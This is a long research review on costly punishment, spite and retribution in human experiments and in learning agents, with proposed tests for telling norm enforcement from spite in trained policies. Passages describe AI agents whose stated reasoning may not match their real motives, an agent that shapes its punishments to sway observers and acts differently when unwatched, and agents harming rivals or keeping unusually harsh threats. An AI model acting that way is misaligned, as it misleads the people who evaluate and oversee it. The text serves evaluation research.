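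To rule out motives that depend only on income, the experimenters included games in which the computer made all the trustee's decisions. Someone who dislikes inequality, or other people's income in general, has as much reason to fine a trustee when the computer keeps the money for him as when he chooses to keep it. Punishers fined less in these games than when the trustee had deliberately returned nothing. They may also have had some dislike of inequality or some general spite, but neither can explain the difference.

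Hidden fines may also have come from habit. In everyday life, cheats usually notice when someone punishes them, so people could learn to punish cheating because it works and then do the same in a laboratory where it doesn't. Their behaviour would look retributive even if they had no wish to see the target suffer.

Punishers fined more in open games, where the offender learned of the fine, than in hidden ones, and Crockett and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of the wish to deter. This measure isolates its motive less well than the measure of retribution does. The avenger in Giardini and colleagues' model also wants the offender to know about the punishment, as a matter of honour, and would therefore pay more for an open fine even without caring what the offender does next.

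After the games, the punishers rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher added more to their fines when the trustee would find out, with a correlation of 0.42. But ratings of retribution did not correlate with retributive fines, which punishers paid to impose on cheats in secret.

### Harm with no violation to punish

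The experiments described so far all gave people something to retaliate against. To find unprovoked spite, researchers have let people destroy each other's money when nobody has broken a norm.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, brought 116 people into a laboratory in groups of four. The players first placed bets. Two in each group received larger stakes, and later a gift of 500 units of the game's currency, because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Every player could then pay to "burn" the others' money, at a price of 2% to 25% of the amount destroyed. Of the players, 62.5% did so, and players lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings. The share who burned money didn't depend on the price, though even the highest price was low compared with the cost of fines in the other experiments.

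The burners took the most from the richest players, and the disadvantaged players targeted money from the gifts more than money from bets. The favoured players had broken no rule, but others could still resent inequality or an undeserved advantage. Fear of attack was another possible motive, since everyone had to decide without knowing what the others would do. One favoured player, who expected the others to attack, wrote "I fried them first" in a questionnaire.

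In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced the role of fear by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. Players whose own choices counted could not be hurt by anyone else's choices, so they had no financial reason to consider what others might do. Almost half of the participants still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. Fear therefore cannot have been the only reason, but inequality and anger at what other players had probably chosen to do could still have contributed.

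Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also tried to remove inequality. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, with the same expected income for everyone. After each round, they played a "joy-of-destruction game" in pairs, in which each player could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings at no cost to themselves. In the open version, players could see what their partner had done. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so a player could rarely be sure who was responsible for a loss.

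Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. The amount they destroyed did not depend noticeably on their own earnings or on how much they had lost in the previous round. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to pleasure in being nasty, and they think players in the open version held back because they feared retaliation. They acknowledge that players may instead have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do it. The experiment had only 20 pairs, each playing several rounds together, so a few feuding pairs could have had a large effect on the results.

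*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) used a single-round version of the experiment, which removed the chance to retaliate later. People had to pay to destroy another person's money, and they did so more often when chance might have destroyed it anyway, which hid their role. This suggests that hiding the act increased destruction more by letting people avoid feeling responsible than by protecting them from retaliation. Both explanations assume a wish to harm someone who has done nothing, but neither experiment tested for that wish separately from the fear of being a victim.

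*Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) reports an experiment that separated the motives. In it, 300 students in the Czech Republic played a single-round game in which each of two players had 60 crowns (about €2.30) and could destroy 30 of the partner's for free. The students also decided what to do if they knew that their partner had destroyed money, and if they knew that the partner had not. In a further task, they had 30 crowns and could reduce the 60 crowns of someone who had no decision to make. The three answers sorted almost all the students into four types.

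| Type | Partner destroyed money | Partner did not | Richer partner with no choice | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Destroys | Destroys | Destroys | 1.7% |
| Reciprocal | Destroys | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Destroys | Leaves alone | Destroys | 6% |
| Nice | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | 45.3% |

The remaining 2% gave inconsistent answers. Only five of the 300 students were spiteful in this sense, and some of them may have wanted to be ahead rather than to do harm. Destroying money was free, so even a mild desire to do it should have shown up. In the ordinary version of the game, where the players chose simultaneously, 8.6% destroyed money. More than half of those who did were reciprocal types, and about a fifth were spiteful.

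Staněk and colleagues also repeated the comparison between open and hidden destruction and found no significant difference. They calculated that their study had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's, in which the share of people destroying money rose from 10% to 25% when chance could hide their actions. That increase therefore seems to be weak evidence that many people enjoy harming others.

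A small amount of unprovoked destruction does seem to remain under these controls. In *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, Jeon and Mago (2026) review the joy-of-destruction experiments and conclude that people still destroy money when standard strategic and distributive explanations don't apply. The Czech results suggest that such people may be rare, at least among students playing for small sums.

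Whether the much larger reciprocal group was spiteful depends on the definition. Staněk and colleagues do not call these students spiteful, because they would leave a peaceful partner alone. But destroying the money of someone who had already chosen earned them nothing, and in a single-round game it could not protect them from that person later. If they wanted the other player to lose money, they were vengeful, which Macé and colleagues' definition counts as spiteful.

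## Which tests could separate the two in a trained policy?

Experimenters who study people remove one reason to punish and see whether the punishment continues. They can do this more precisely with a trained policy, because a simulator lets them save a game mid-round, change one fact, such as how much player 4 contributed, and run each version a thousand times. But the changed situation may never have occurred in training, so the policy's response could show why it punished before, or only how it generalises to new situations.

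A single test rarely separates norm enforcement from spite, so it helps to predict what each kind of agent would do across a set of tests. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) did this for people. Their 2,010 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States made 12 decisions across six games about whether to fine a player. Each of nine strategies implied a different pattern of fines. The most common strategy was never to punish. Among people who did punish, the choices fitted a wish for equal payoffs better than a wish to change behaviour.

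Tests of artificial agents should avoid a weakness in that set of games. The "deterrent" and "revenge" patterns differ in only one of the 12 decisions, which is whether to fine a player who gained from a theft that a computer chose. Someone who wants deliberate thieves to suffer, but doesn't blame a player for a computer's choice, would count as a deterrer. All six games were also single encounters, so the decisions didn't vary in whether a fine could change anything later.

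### Six things to measure

An enforcer's fines should depend on the violation. To measure this, an evaluator can save the game just before player 4 contributes, force a contribution of 0 in one copy and 20 in the other, and subtract the rate at which the policy fines player 4 after compliance from the rate after the violation. A policy that fines every free rider and no contributor scores 100 percentage points. The evaluator should also adjust the players' totals so that their ranking is the same in both copies, because free riding makes player 4 richer and a spiteful rival would fine it for being richer alone. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) made a related check on agents they had trained to reciprocate, and found that co-players' behaviour strongly influenced those agents.

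An agent that punishes to deter also needs someone to influence. The measure is the punishment rate after a violation when the fine can change later behaviour, minus the rate when it cannot. An evaluator can remove the influence by announcing the last round, hiding the fine from the target and any onlookers, or scripting a target that never changes its behaviour. A scripted target is useful only if the agent has had time to notice that fines don't affect what the target does.

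*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports a partial version of this test on agents built from the language model GPT-4o. Each agent saw one player refuse to share $10 with another, and could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. The share of agents that punished was 64.8% when a later partner would learn of the decision and 48.9% when the partner would not. Cross and colleagues attribute the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness. But the private condition hid the decision only from the later partner, so it removed the benefit to the punisher's reputation, while punishment could still have influenced the selfish player. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. Every agent punished when the prompts did not describe a distinct personality for each one.

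An evaluator can estimate how much an agent values harm itself by testing it in an announced last round, where a fine can bring no later benefit. Each token spent removes *m* tokens from the target, and the evaluator lowers *m* until the agent stops fining. An agent that puts a weight of −*β* on the target's tokens will fine as long as *βm* > 1, so if it stops at *m*\*, then *β* is about 1/*m*\*. The test should start with a high *m*, because at the usual rate of three tokens removed per token spent, an agent with a weight of −0.3 would fine nobody in the last round and would appear to have no spite. The stopping point is less informative in earlier rounds, because an agent that fines to deter will spend many tokens on a fine that works if it expects a long game. Researchers have varied how much language models must spend to punish, but using the stopping point to estimate *β* seems to be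 only a proposal so far.

To test for proportion, the evaluator can record how often the agent keeps fining a target that has gone back to contributing. It can also divide the harm the agent does by the smallest harm that would have made the violation unprofitable. A ratio above 1 means the agent did more harm than deterrence needed. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) includes written scenarios in which someone with the power to punish a broken agreement can do so harshly, proportionately or leniently. Some scenarios describe the relationship as repeated and others as one-shot, so they could also test for influence. However, a model's choices in written scenarios may differ from what it does during a game.

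Offering a harmless remedy tests whether the agent fines to hurt the target or only to change its behavior. Suppose player 2 can pay 1 token to send a message that makes player 4 contribute just as reliably as a five-token fine would. A deterrer should choose the message because it is cheaper. An agent that chooses the fine pays 4 extra tokens and gets only the target's loss in return. The evaluator must make sure the agent has learned that the message works, because an agent that has never seen a message succeed may have good reason to stay with the fine.

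Finally, the evaluator can change the norm. Suppose the group decides that everyone must keep at least 10 tokens in reserve. Contributing 20 is now a violation, and contributing nothing is allowed. An agent that enforces the group's standard should start fining full contributors and leave the free rider alone. Many of those fines would be antisocial punishment by the definition Herrmann and colleagues applied to people, even though they enforce the current norm. An agent that punishes to protect its own income would keep fining the free rider, who still costs it 8 tokens per round. Neither this test nor the harmless remedy appears to have been tried on trained agents.

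### What five kinds of agent would do

The table gives predictions for five pure types. The habitual agent learned to fine free riders because doing so increased its reward in training, and it doesn't work out the consequences each time.

| Test | Deterrence planner | Habit without planning | Retributive agent | Rival-beater | Generally spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target complied instead | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fines whoever leads | Fines anyone |
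| Fine cannot influence anyone | Stops | Continues, unless training covered this case | Continues | Continues if rank still counts | Continues |
| Last-round harm becomes expensive | Was not fining | Continues until retrained | Stops at its limit | Stops when the fee exceeds the value of the rank | Stops at its limit |
| Target complies again | Stops | Stops | Usually stops | Stops once ahead | Continues |
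| Larger fines become possible | Fines just enough to deter | Fines the usual amount | Fines more | Fines enough to get ahead | Fines more |
| Cheaper, harmless remedy works as well | Uses the remedy | Fines until retrained | Fines | Fines if it needs the rank | Fines |
| Norm switches to another act | Fines what costs it reward | Fines the old violation | Fines the new violation | Fines whoever leads | Fines anyone |

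No single test in the table separates all five agents. Removing influence, the test that experimenters have used most with people, identifies the planner but doesn't distinguish among the other four. A real policy may also mix motives. For example, an agent that fines mainly to deter but also places some value on violators' losses would stop fining in some last rounds and not in others, depending on the price of fining.

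### Two policies with the same log

An example from the public goods game shows how completely training can hide the difference between norm enforcement and spite. Suppose only player 2 can fine, and it may spend at most 5 tokens on any one player per round. Player 4 contributes nothing until a fine makes free riding worse than contributing, and from then on it contributes 20. The fine has to be five points, which leaves player 4 with 29 tokens instead of the 32 it would earn by contributing. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8, so four more rounds follow on average.

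A planner that maximizes only its own tokens spends 5 on a fine for an expected return of 8 × 4 = 32 from later contributions. A retributive policy also puts a weight of −0.5 on violators' tokens, so the free rider's loss of 15 is worth 7.5 to it, which covers the cost of the fine even without later contributions. Both policies spend 5 tokens to fine player 4, the free rider, in the first round and nothing after that, and neither ever fines a contributor, so their logs would be identical even over a million training games.

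| Situation | Planner spends | Retributive policy spends |
|---|---|---|
| Training: player 4 free rides | 5 | 5 |
| Training: everyone contributes | 0 | 0 |
| Probe: player 4 free rides in an announced last round | 0 | 5 |
| Probe: ordinary round, with the limit raised to 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Probe: last round, with each token removing only 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last round, the fine would cost the planner 5 tokens for no return, but it would leave the retributive policy 2.5 better off. When the limit rises to 10, the planner gains nothing by spending a sixth token, while each additional token is worth a net 0.5 to the retributive policy. The retributive policy therefore removes 30 tokens when 15 would have been enough, a harm ratio of 2. The final probe fails to separate the two policies because the retributive policy fines only if each token it spends removes more than two, and in this probe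 each token removes too few.

### How much punishment is enough?

The harm ratio requires knowing the smallest sufficient punishment. In the public goods game, one subtraction is enough to calculate this, but in a grid world the gain from each violation is not given. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) gives a way to calculate the smallest sufficient punishment for two-player Markov games.

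They first train two policies for each player. One maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and they call it cooperative. The other maximises only the player's own reward, and they call it defecting. Their agent begins by cooperating and checks every action its partner takes. If the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from the partner's actual action, and many times from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. In both sets of simulations, the two players cooperate afterwards. The difference is what the partner gained by departing, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call the debit:

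*D* = *Q*(*s*, actual action) − *Q*(*s*, cooperative action),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the partner's expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent keeps a running total and ignores it while it is below a threshold, which makes allowance for errors in the simulations. Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent defects for *k* steps and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. It chooses *k* by simulation, so that the partner loses more than *α* times the debit, with *α* greater than 1.

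In the public goods game, the debit for contributing nothing is 44 − 32 = 12. If the other three players withheld their contributions in response, player 4 would earn 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12 per round. With *α* = 1.5, its loss has to exceed 18, so they would withhold for two rounds. Each of the four players would then lose 24 tokens, for a total of 96. The five-point fine takes away only 20 tokens in total, because the bystanders lose nothing.

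Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agent in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two of their agents playing together averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors. A partner earned 33 points more by always cooperating with their agent than by always defecting. A new, selfish learner trained against their fixed agent learned to cooperate, which is direct evidence that the punishment was enough to deter defection.

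They also tried a "grim" agent that defects forever after any departure from the action it expected. It performed almost exactly like a pure defector, averaging 2 points against itself, because it treated every unexpected move as a violation. The debit avoids this mistake by measuring the partner's gain. A partner that reaches the same coin by another route gains nothing, so the agent does not punish it.

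Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, started from the punisher's cost instead. Their punisher picks a policy in advance, assuming that the target will then respond in whatever way is best for itself. Among all policies that hold the target's expected payoff to a cap *θ* or below, a Stackelberg punishment is the one that leaves the punisher best off:

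maximise *V*(punisher) subject to *V*(target) ≤ *θ*.

They applied it to a virtual self-driving car that met a human driver at a one-lane bridge. The human earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds before finishing. Some people took the bridge when the car had the right of way, which forced a cautious car to back off. In the experimental group, the car drove slowly enough in the next round to hold that person's payoff to 2 cents, then followed the ordinary rules again if the person did. Blocking the bridge indefinitely would have hurt the driver more. With no cap, the best policy for the car was always to go first, whoever had the right of way.

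All 16 people in the control group who took the bridge out of turn did so again. In the experimental group, 14 of 31 did it only once, a significant difference (*p* = 0.0016). But the punishing car also honked, and Cooper and colleagues did not separate the effect of the horn from the effect of the delay. They used only one cap, so a milder one might have worked too.

Neither paper used its calculation to test for spite, but an evaluator could. The debit gives a standard for how much harm is enough, and the Stackelberg calculation gives the smallest loss at which the agent could have imposed it. Excess harm is better evidence of spite than excess loss to the punisher, because a punisher that loses more than necessary may just be bad at planning, and a spiteful agent that plans well would lose no more than it had to. However, a Stackelberg punishment may itself do more harm than necessary,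 because the cap sets no lower limit on the target's payoff and a harsher policy may be better for the punisher.

A fine that looks excessive can be proportionate if violations often go unnoticed. If player 2 catches only half of player 4's free riding, the fine has to exceed 24 tokens to outweigh a gain of 12. That takes nine points, rather than the five that would be enough if player 2 caught every violation. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the agent could observe before calling the extra harm spite.

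### Threats that training never corrects

A policy's harshest punishments may also be missing from its training log. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate because of a grim trigger, a threat never to cooperate again after a single defection. If the threat works perfectly, no agent defects, so none carries it out. Training then does nothing to make the punishment milder, because its excess severity never reduces reward.

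In the public goods game, a policy that would fine a free rider five points and one that would fine it ten points both earn 32 tokens per round while everyone contributes. If accidental free riding happened once in 1,000 rounds, the harsher policy would lose 5 extra tokens each time, an average of 0.005 per round. The learning algorithm would therefore get very little reward signal for choosing between them. Macé and colleagues add that training might favour an intrinsic desire to punish because it is simpler to represent than a calculation of when punishment is beneficial.

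This argument applies only where violations are rare. In Coins, the grim agent constantly saw unexpected moves and scored poorly as a result, so a developer who trained it there would have had plenty of evidence against it. The argument matters most for groups that appear most successful, where agents comply so reliably that nobody has seen a punishment.

An evaluator therefore has to create the violations. A scripted player could contribute for 50 rounds, free ride once and then contribute again, while the evaluator measures how much harm follows and for how long. Macé and colleagues also suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising any spiteful behaviour the search finds. The evaluator would need to keep some of those inputs out of training, since good behaviour on the penalised cases might not extend to others.

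### Habit or a taste for harm?

A policy that keeps fining free riders in an announced last round may be spiteful, or it may never have learned that last rounds are different. A model-free learner, which learns the value of actions from experience without predicting their consequences, is likely to miss this difference. If its observations in training did not include the number of rounds left, it has one value for fining a free rider, averaged over all rounds. In the worked case that value is 32 − 5 = 27 tokens. Announcing the last round does not lower it, so the agent fines player 4 even without a preference for harming others.

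Training the agent on games with announced last rounds would rule out this explanation. A model-free learner would eventually stop fining in those rounds, because each fine costs 5 tokens and returns nothing. But an agent that had acquired a taste for harm might stop too, because training on tokens alone penalises its fines as well. It could learn to hold back in last rounds and keep the taste in all other rounds. The training could therefore remove the last-round fines that the test relies on to detect spite.

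Comparing fines with a harmless habit might help. The evaluator could train the agent to pay 5 tokens for a signal that raises later contributions as much as a fine does, then change the environment so that neither raises contributions. If the agent gives up both at the same rate, habit is enough to explain the fines. If it drops the signal quickly but keeps fining, that is some evidence that it values the harm. The two actions would have to be equally common and equally profitable before the change, because learners also give up well-practised actions more slowly.

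### Inferring motives from many choices

Instead of judging each probe separately, an evaluator could fit a model of the punisher to all its choices at once. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built such a model to explain how people judge authorities. It assumes that an authority scores each possible response, from doing nothing to punishing harshly, by adding up three considerations:

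*U* = *α*(target) × effect on the target + *α*(justice) × proportionality + *α*(self) × effect on the authority,

leaving out some constants. Proportionality is highest when the harm matches the wrongness of the act. A negative *α*(target) means that the authority wants to harm the target regardless of what it did. The authority usually, but not always, picks the response with the highest score. An observer who sees the choice can then work backwards with Bayes' rule to the weights that probably produced it, and to how wrong the act probably was.

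More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a proportionate authority and a spiteful one would each punish a serious violation harshly 90% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after seeing any number of serious violations punished harshly. Now suppose the spiteful authority would also punish a harmless act harshly 90% of the time, and the proportionate one 5% of the time. Seeing a single harmless act punished harshly would raise the observer's probability of spite from 50% to about 95%.

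Radkani and colleagues found something similar in people. They told one group of participants that an invented act called "daxing" was harmful and another that it was harmless. Both groups then read that an authority had punished it harshly on four consecutive days. Afterwards, the groups still differed by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale on how wrong daxing was. They also differed by about 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice, although both had started out uncertain. Two teams auditing the same agent could diverge in the same way if they disagreed about the norm.

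The model describes how observers reason, and its assumptions about authorities need not be true. It also treats proportionality as one motive, although a proportionate punisher may want retribution or deterrence. Radkani and colleagues leave that distinction to future models. To separate all five agents in the table, an evaluator would have to add terms for later behaviour and rank, and probes that vary each. In related work, *Using cognitive models to reveal value* (2025) fits models of human cognition to language models' behaviour to infer their values, but it studies polite language rather than punishment.

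An agent that knows somebody is judging it could also choose its punishments to influence that judgment. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* simulates an authority that punishes to improve its audience's opinion of its character. An observer who saw only the public punishments might think such an authority cares about justice. Comparing an agent's public and private choices, as Cross and colleagues did, would help to expose this motive, provided the agent believes that nobody is watching the private ones.

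### Looking inside the agent

Language models often write out their reasoning before acting, but evidence from humans suggests caution in using that reasoning to explain why they punish. Claessens and colleagues found that people have some insight into their own punishment strategies. But in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, people's ratings of their retributive motives did not track the fines they imposed in secret. A review that Macé and colleagues quote reports that people cite deterrence to justify revenge, but base its severity more on the original offence than on what would prevent another. A language model trained on human writing could give the same justification whether or not deterrence influenced its choice.

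The evaluator can check a stated reason against the probes. If an agent writes that it is fining player 4 to secure contributions in later rounds, it should stop fining when there are no later rounds. The evaluator could also edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "four rounds remain" with "no rounds remain", and see whether the fine changes. With access to the network's internal states, the evaluator could look for a signal that represents the number of rounds left, alter it and check for the same change. These tests are still only proposals when applied to punishment.

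For agents that learn values, a simpler inspection is to have the agent learn a separate value for each source of reward instead of one number per action. In the worked case, a habitual agent that fined player 4 in the last round would have −5 under fees, +32 under later contributions and nothing under harm. The +32 is out of date, which shows that the fine is a mistake about the future. An agent whose reward included violators' losses would also have +7.5 under harm. The method can find a taste for harm only if the designer listed harm as a source of reward. It would miss spite that a large network had picked up as a proxy for winning or by imitating people.

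## When do learning agents come to punish cooperators?

Agents can punish cooperators only if their environment allows it, and in many models it doesn't. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that costly punishment can become established in a population if players may opt out of the public goods game. In their model, though, only contributors could punish.

More recent models often keep this restriction. In Zhao and colleagues' model, Q-learning agents on a grid punished only when they cooperated. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, compared two kinds of punisher. One always imposed the same fine on defectors, while the other doubled both the fine and its own fee in groups where at least half the members contributed. With the second kind, fines about 15% lower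 were enough to eliminate defectors. But defectors in this model cannot fine anyone, so it doesn't show whether the lower fines would still be enough if they could.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) observe that most models leave out antisocial strategies from the start because they seem paradoxical. But many people followed such strategies in the 16-city experiments described earlier.

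### What happens when anyone may punish

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed the restriction on who can punish whom. In their model, players meet once in random groups, and each contributes, defects or stays out for a fixed payoff. Those who stay out are called loners. Every player then decides separately whether to fine the group's contributors, defectors and loners. Three actions and eight combinations of fines make 24 strategies, compared with four in earlier models. Higher-earning strategies spread through the population, and occasionally a player switches to a new one.

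In one example, groups have five members and contributing costs 1. The pool triples and is split equally among those who take part, while a loner gets 1. Imposing a fine costs the punisher 0.3 and takes 1 from the target.

Without fines, the population cycles from contributors to defectors to loners and back. Five contributors earn 2 each. If a defector replaces one of them, it earns 2.4 and the remaining contributors earn 1.4, so defectors spread. Once everyone defects, they all earn 0 while a loner earns 1, so loners spread. Once nearly everyone is a loner, two contributors who land in the same group share the pool and earn 2 each, so contributors spread again.

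Fines can stop this cycle at any of its three stages.

| Group of five | Without fines | If the majority fines the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Four contributors, one defector | Defector 2.4, contributors 1.4 | Defector −1.6, contributors 1.1 |
| Four defectors, one loner | Loner 1, defectors 0 | Loner −3, defectors −0.3 |
| Three loners, two contributors | Contributors 2, loners 1 | Contributors −1, loners 0.4 |

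The top row is the familiar case of contributors defending themselves against free riders. The bottom row shows antisocial punishment, in which loners put nothing into the pool and each give up 0.6 to fine those who did. The contributors lose so much more than the loners that their strategy no longer spreads.

Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs. Cooperation averaged 34% without punishment and 87% when only contributors could punish. When anyone could punish, cooperation fell back to 34%. Strategies that punished contributors (40%) were about as common as strategies that punished defectors (41%).

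Loners made up roughly four fifths of the players who fined contributors. Defectors had less reason to fine contributors, because a contributor among four defectors already earns less than the defectors do, so they don't need fines to keep contributors out. Loners are the main threat to defectors, and the most common defecting strategy fined only loners.

In a version without loners, the whole population defected, and half of these defectors would have fined contributors. This even split is consistent with fining having no effect, since there were almost no contributors to fine. When Rand and Nowak made a strategy's spread depend less on its payoff, more contributors survived, and defectors who fined them became the most common type. Each fine lowers the defector's payoff less than the contributor's, so it widens the defector's lead.

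Stronger fines did not help cooperation. In the cases where more than 65% of players cooperated, the average fine was only 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all cases. Strong fines protect every strategy equally well, including defecting and staying out.

The loners avoid the game and then seek out its players to fine them, which is an odd basis for a general conclusion. Rand and Nowak recruited 196 participants online to test whether people behave similarly. Those who opted out of one game for a fixed payment later spent more on fining full contributors in a compulsory game (*p* = 0.003), even after adjusting for their own lower contributions. This fits the model, but Rand and Nowak acknowledge other possible explanations.

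The result also depends on letting loners punish. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand cite an earlier model by García and Traulsen. In that model, evolution favoured cooperation again when defectors could fine contributors but loners could not. A designer who lets agents leave a shared task may therefore want to know whether agents who leave can still fine those who stay.

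In their review, Perc and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishment makes sanctioning ineffective, and ask whether rewards would support cooperation better. The evidence they discuss comes mainly from models that Rand, a co-author of the review, helped build. They also note that no one in their own field, statistical physics, had yet made a dedicated study of antisocial punishment.

When a loner fines another player, both lose in the short run, so the fine is spiteful under the biologists' cost-based definition. The motive-based definition doesn't apply, because a strategy in this model is a fixed rule without preferences. Players using the most successful rules almost never fined others who made the same choice as they did. In a log, this pattern would look much like group-specific spite, although the rules spread only because they kept competitors out.

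### From evolution to learning

A strategy in these models spreads by earning more than the others, but a reinforcement learner compares the rewards of its own actions. In the bottom row of the table, a loner that fines both contributors earns 0.4 and would earn 1 if it left them alone. A learner would come to prefer not fining them, whatever happens to the contributors.

The evolutionary argument applies again if a developer trains many agents and copies those that outscore their opponents. An agent that gives up 0.6 in reward to reduce the reward of each of two rivals by 1 gains 0.4 relative to each of them. Macé and colleagues warned that this kind of selection could produce spite.

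No published experiment appears to have shown that agents trained on their own reward learned to value harming cooperators for its own sake. When such agents punish cooperators, random exploration, rivalry, retaliation or disagreement about the norm could each explain it.

### Random exploration

A learner has to try an action before it learns what the action is worth, so early in training it will fine both cooperators and defectors. Hauser and colleagues studied how such experimentation affects a population. In their model, players change strategy either by copying a successful player or by picking a strategy at random.

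If players nearly always pick at random, all strategies are about equally common. With the payoffs from the example above and no loners, contributors earn about 0.42 less than defectors when nobody punishes. If a third of players contribute, a third contribute and fine defectors, and a third defect, each defector meets 1.33 punishers on average and loses 1.33. The punishers' fees average 0.2 per contributor across both contributing groups. Contributors now earn about 0.71 more than defectors, because random choice keeps punishers common even though they pay to punish.

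If all eight strategies are available, half the players fine contributors and half fine defectors. Contributors and defectors both lose 2 to fines on average and pay the same fees, so contributors are 0.42 behind, as they were without punishment.

Simulations also covered less frequent experimentation, and punishment still failed to promote cooperation at intermediate and high experimentation rates. Evolution worked against fining cooperators or defectors, so antisocial punishment, the fining of cooperators, persisted only because players kept trying it. When experimentation was common, barring loners (players who opt out of the game) from punishing did not restore cooperation.

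A fine that an agent issues through random exploration is not spite, because the agent did not choose it for its effect on the target. An evaluator can check whether exploration is the cause by switching it off after training and seeing whether the fines stop. But random fines also affect what other agents learn during training. If those agents were fined as often for contributing as for defecting, they may have learned to defect, and switching exploration off later won't undo that.

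### Learning whom to fine

Dasgupta and Musolesi let learning agents fine both cooperators and defectors. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent used one neural network to decide whether to cooperate and another to decide whether to punish. After every round, either the two players could fine each other (direct punishment) or two agents from outside the pair could each fine one of the players (third-party punishment).

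A fine took 3 from its target and 10 from the punisher. In one version, a punisher who fined a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3, and the agents never learned to punish or to cooperate. A good reputation could attract partners in some of these runs, but that was not enough to make punishing worthwhile. In the other version, the punisher got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and cooperation emerged. All the results below come from this second version, so they cannot show that agents would learn to enforce cooperation without a special reward. A punisher who fined a cooperator got no such reward, so it lost the full 10 and also damaged its reputation.

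Agents using direct punishment fined many cooperators during roughly the first 140 episodes. They then learned that fining defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. By the end, they fined almost only defectors. They punished less than the agents in any other condition because few defectors were left.

Agents using third-party punishment aimed more of their early fines at defectors, and cooperation rose sooner. But they never completely stopped fining cooperators. The large losses from those fines help explain why these populations earned less in total despite cooperating more.

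Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the third-party punishers saw too few defectors to learn from because their populations became cooperative so quickly. This could explain why an agent failed to learn that fining defectors was beneficial, but it explains less well why an agent kept fining cooperators, who were plentiful, when it lost 10 each time. Exploration probably accounts for some of these fines. The agents made at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random, and with two options, about half of those would have been fines. However, the direct punishers used the same exploration settings, so exploration alone cannot explain the difference between direct and third-party punishers.

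A wish to harm is an even less likely explanation. An agent that gives up 10 units of reward to take 3 from its target would have to value each unit the target loses at more than three units of its own. Nothing in the training encouraged such a preference, and imperfect learning could produce the same fines.

### Rivalry over resources

An agent may also harm a cooperator because the cooperator is in its way. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in the game Gathering. Two agents collected apples on a small grid. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and grew back after a delay. Either agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent brought no direct reward, and firing used up a step the agent could have spent moving towards an apple.

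The agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Suppose one apple grows every ten steps and the two agents share them equally. Over 40 steps, each gets two apples. An agent that removes its rival for those 40 steps gets four. If apples grow back faster than both agents can collect them, the agent gains nothing by removing its rival and loses the time it spends firing.

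Nobody contributes to a common pool in Gathering, so the closest thing to a cooperator is an agent that collects apples without firing. An agent that tags such a neighbour gains apples, though an observer could easily call this spite because the neighbour did nothing wrong. The results fit instrumental rivalry better than spite, because agents learned to shoot much less where tagging brought no gain, while a spiteful agent would have a reason to fire even when apples were plentiful. However, Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for different levels of scarcity. Moving one trained agent from scarcity to plenty would be a harder test, because it might keep firing from habit.

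Dasgupta and Musolesi describe another form of rivalry, in which agents compete to be chosen as partners and punish their peers to damage their standing. Their own game gave agents little opportunity for this, because a fine took reward from the target without lowering its reputation, and any agent that fined a cooperator lost three points of reputation. If fines were public and counted against the target, agents would have more to gain from fining the most popular cooperator.

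### Retaliation

A free rider that has just been fined may fine the punisher back to deter further fines. The punisher is likely to be a cooperator, since cooperators have the most reason to fine free riders.

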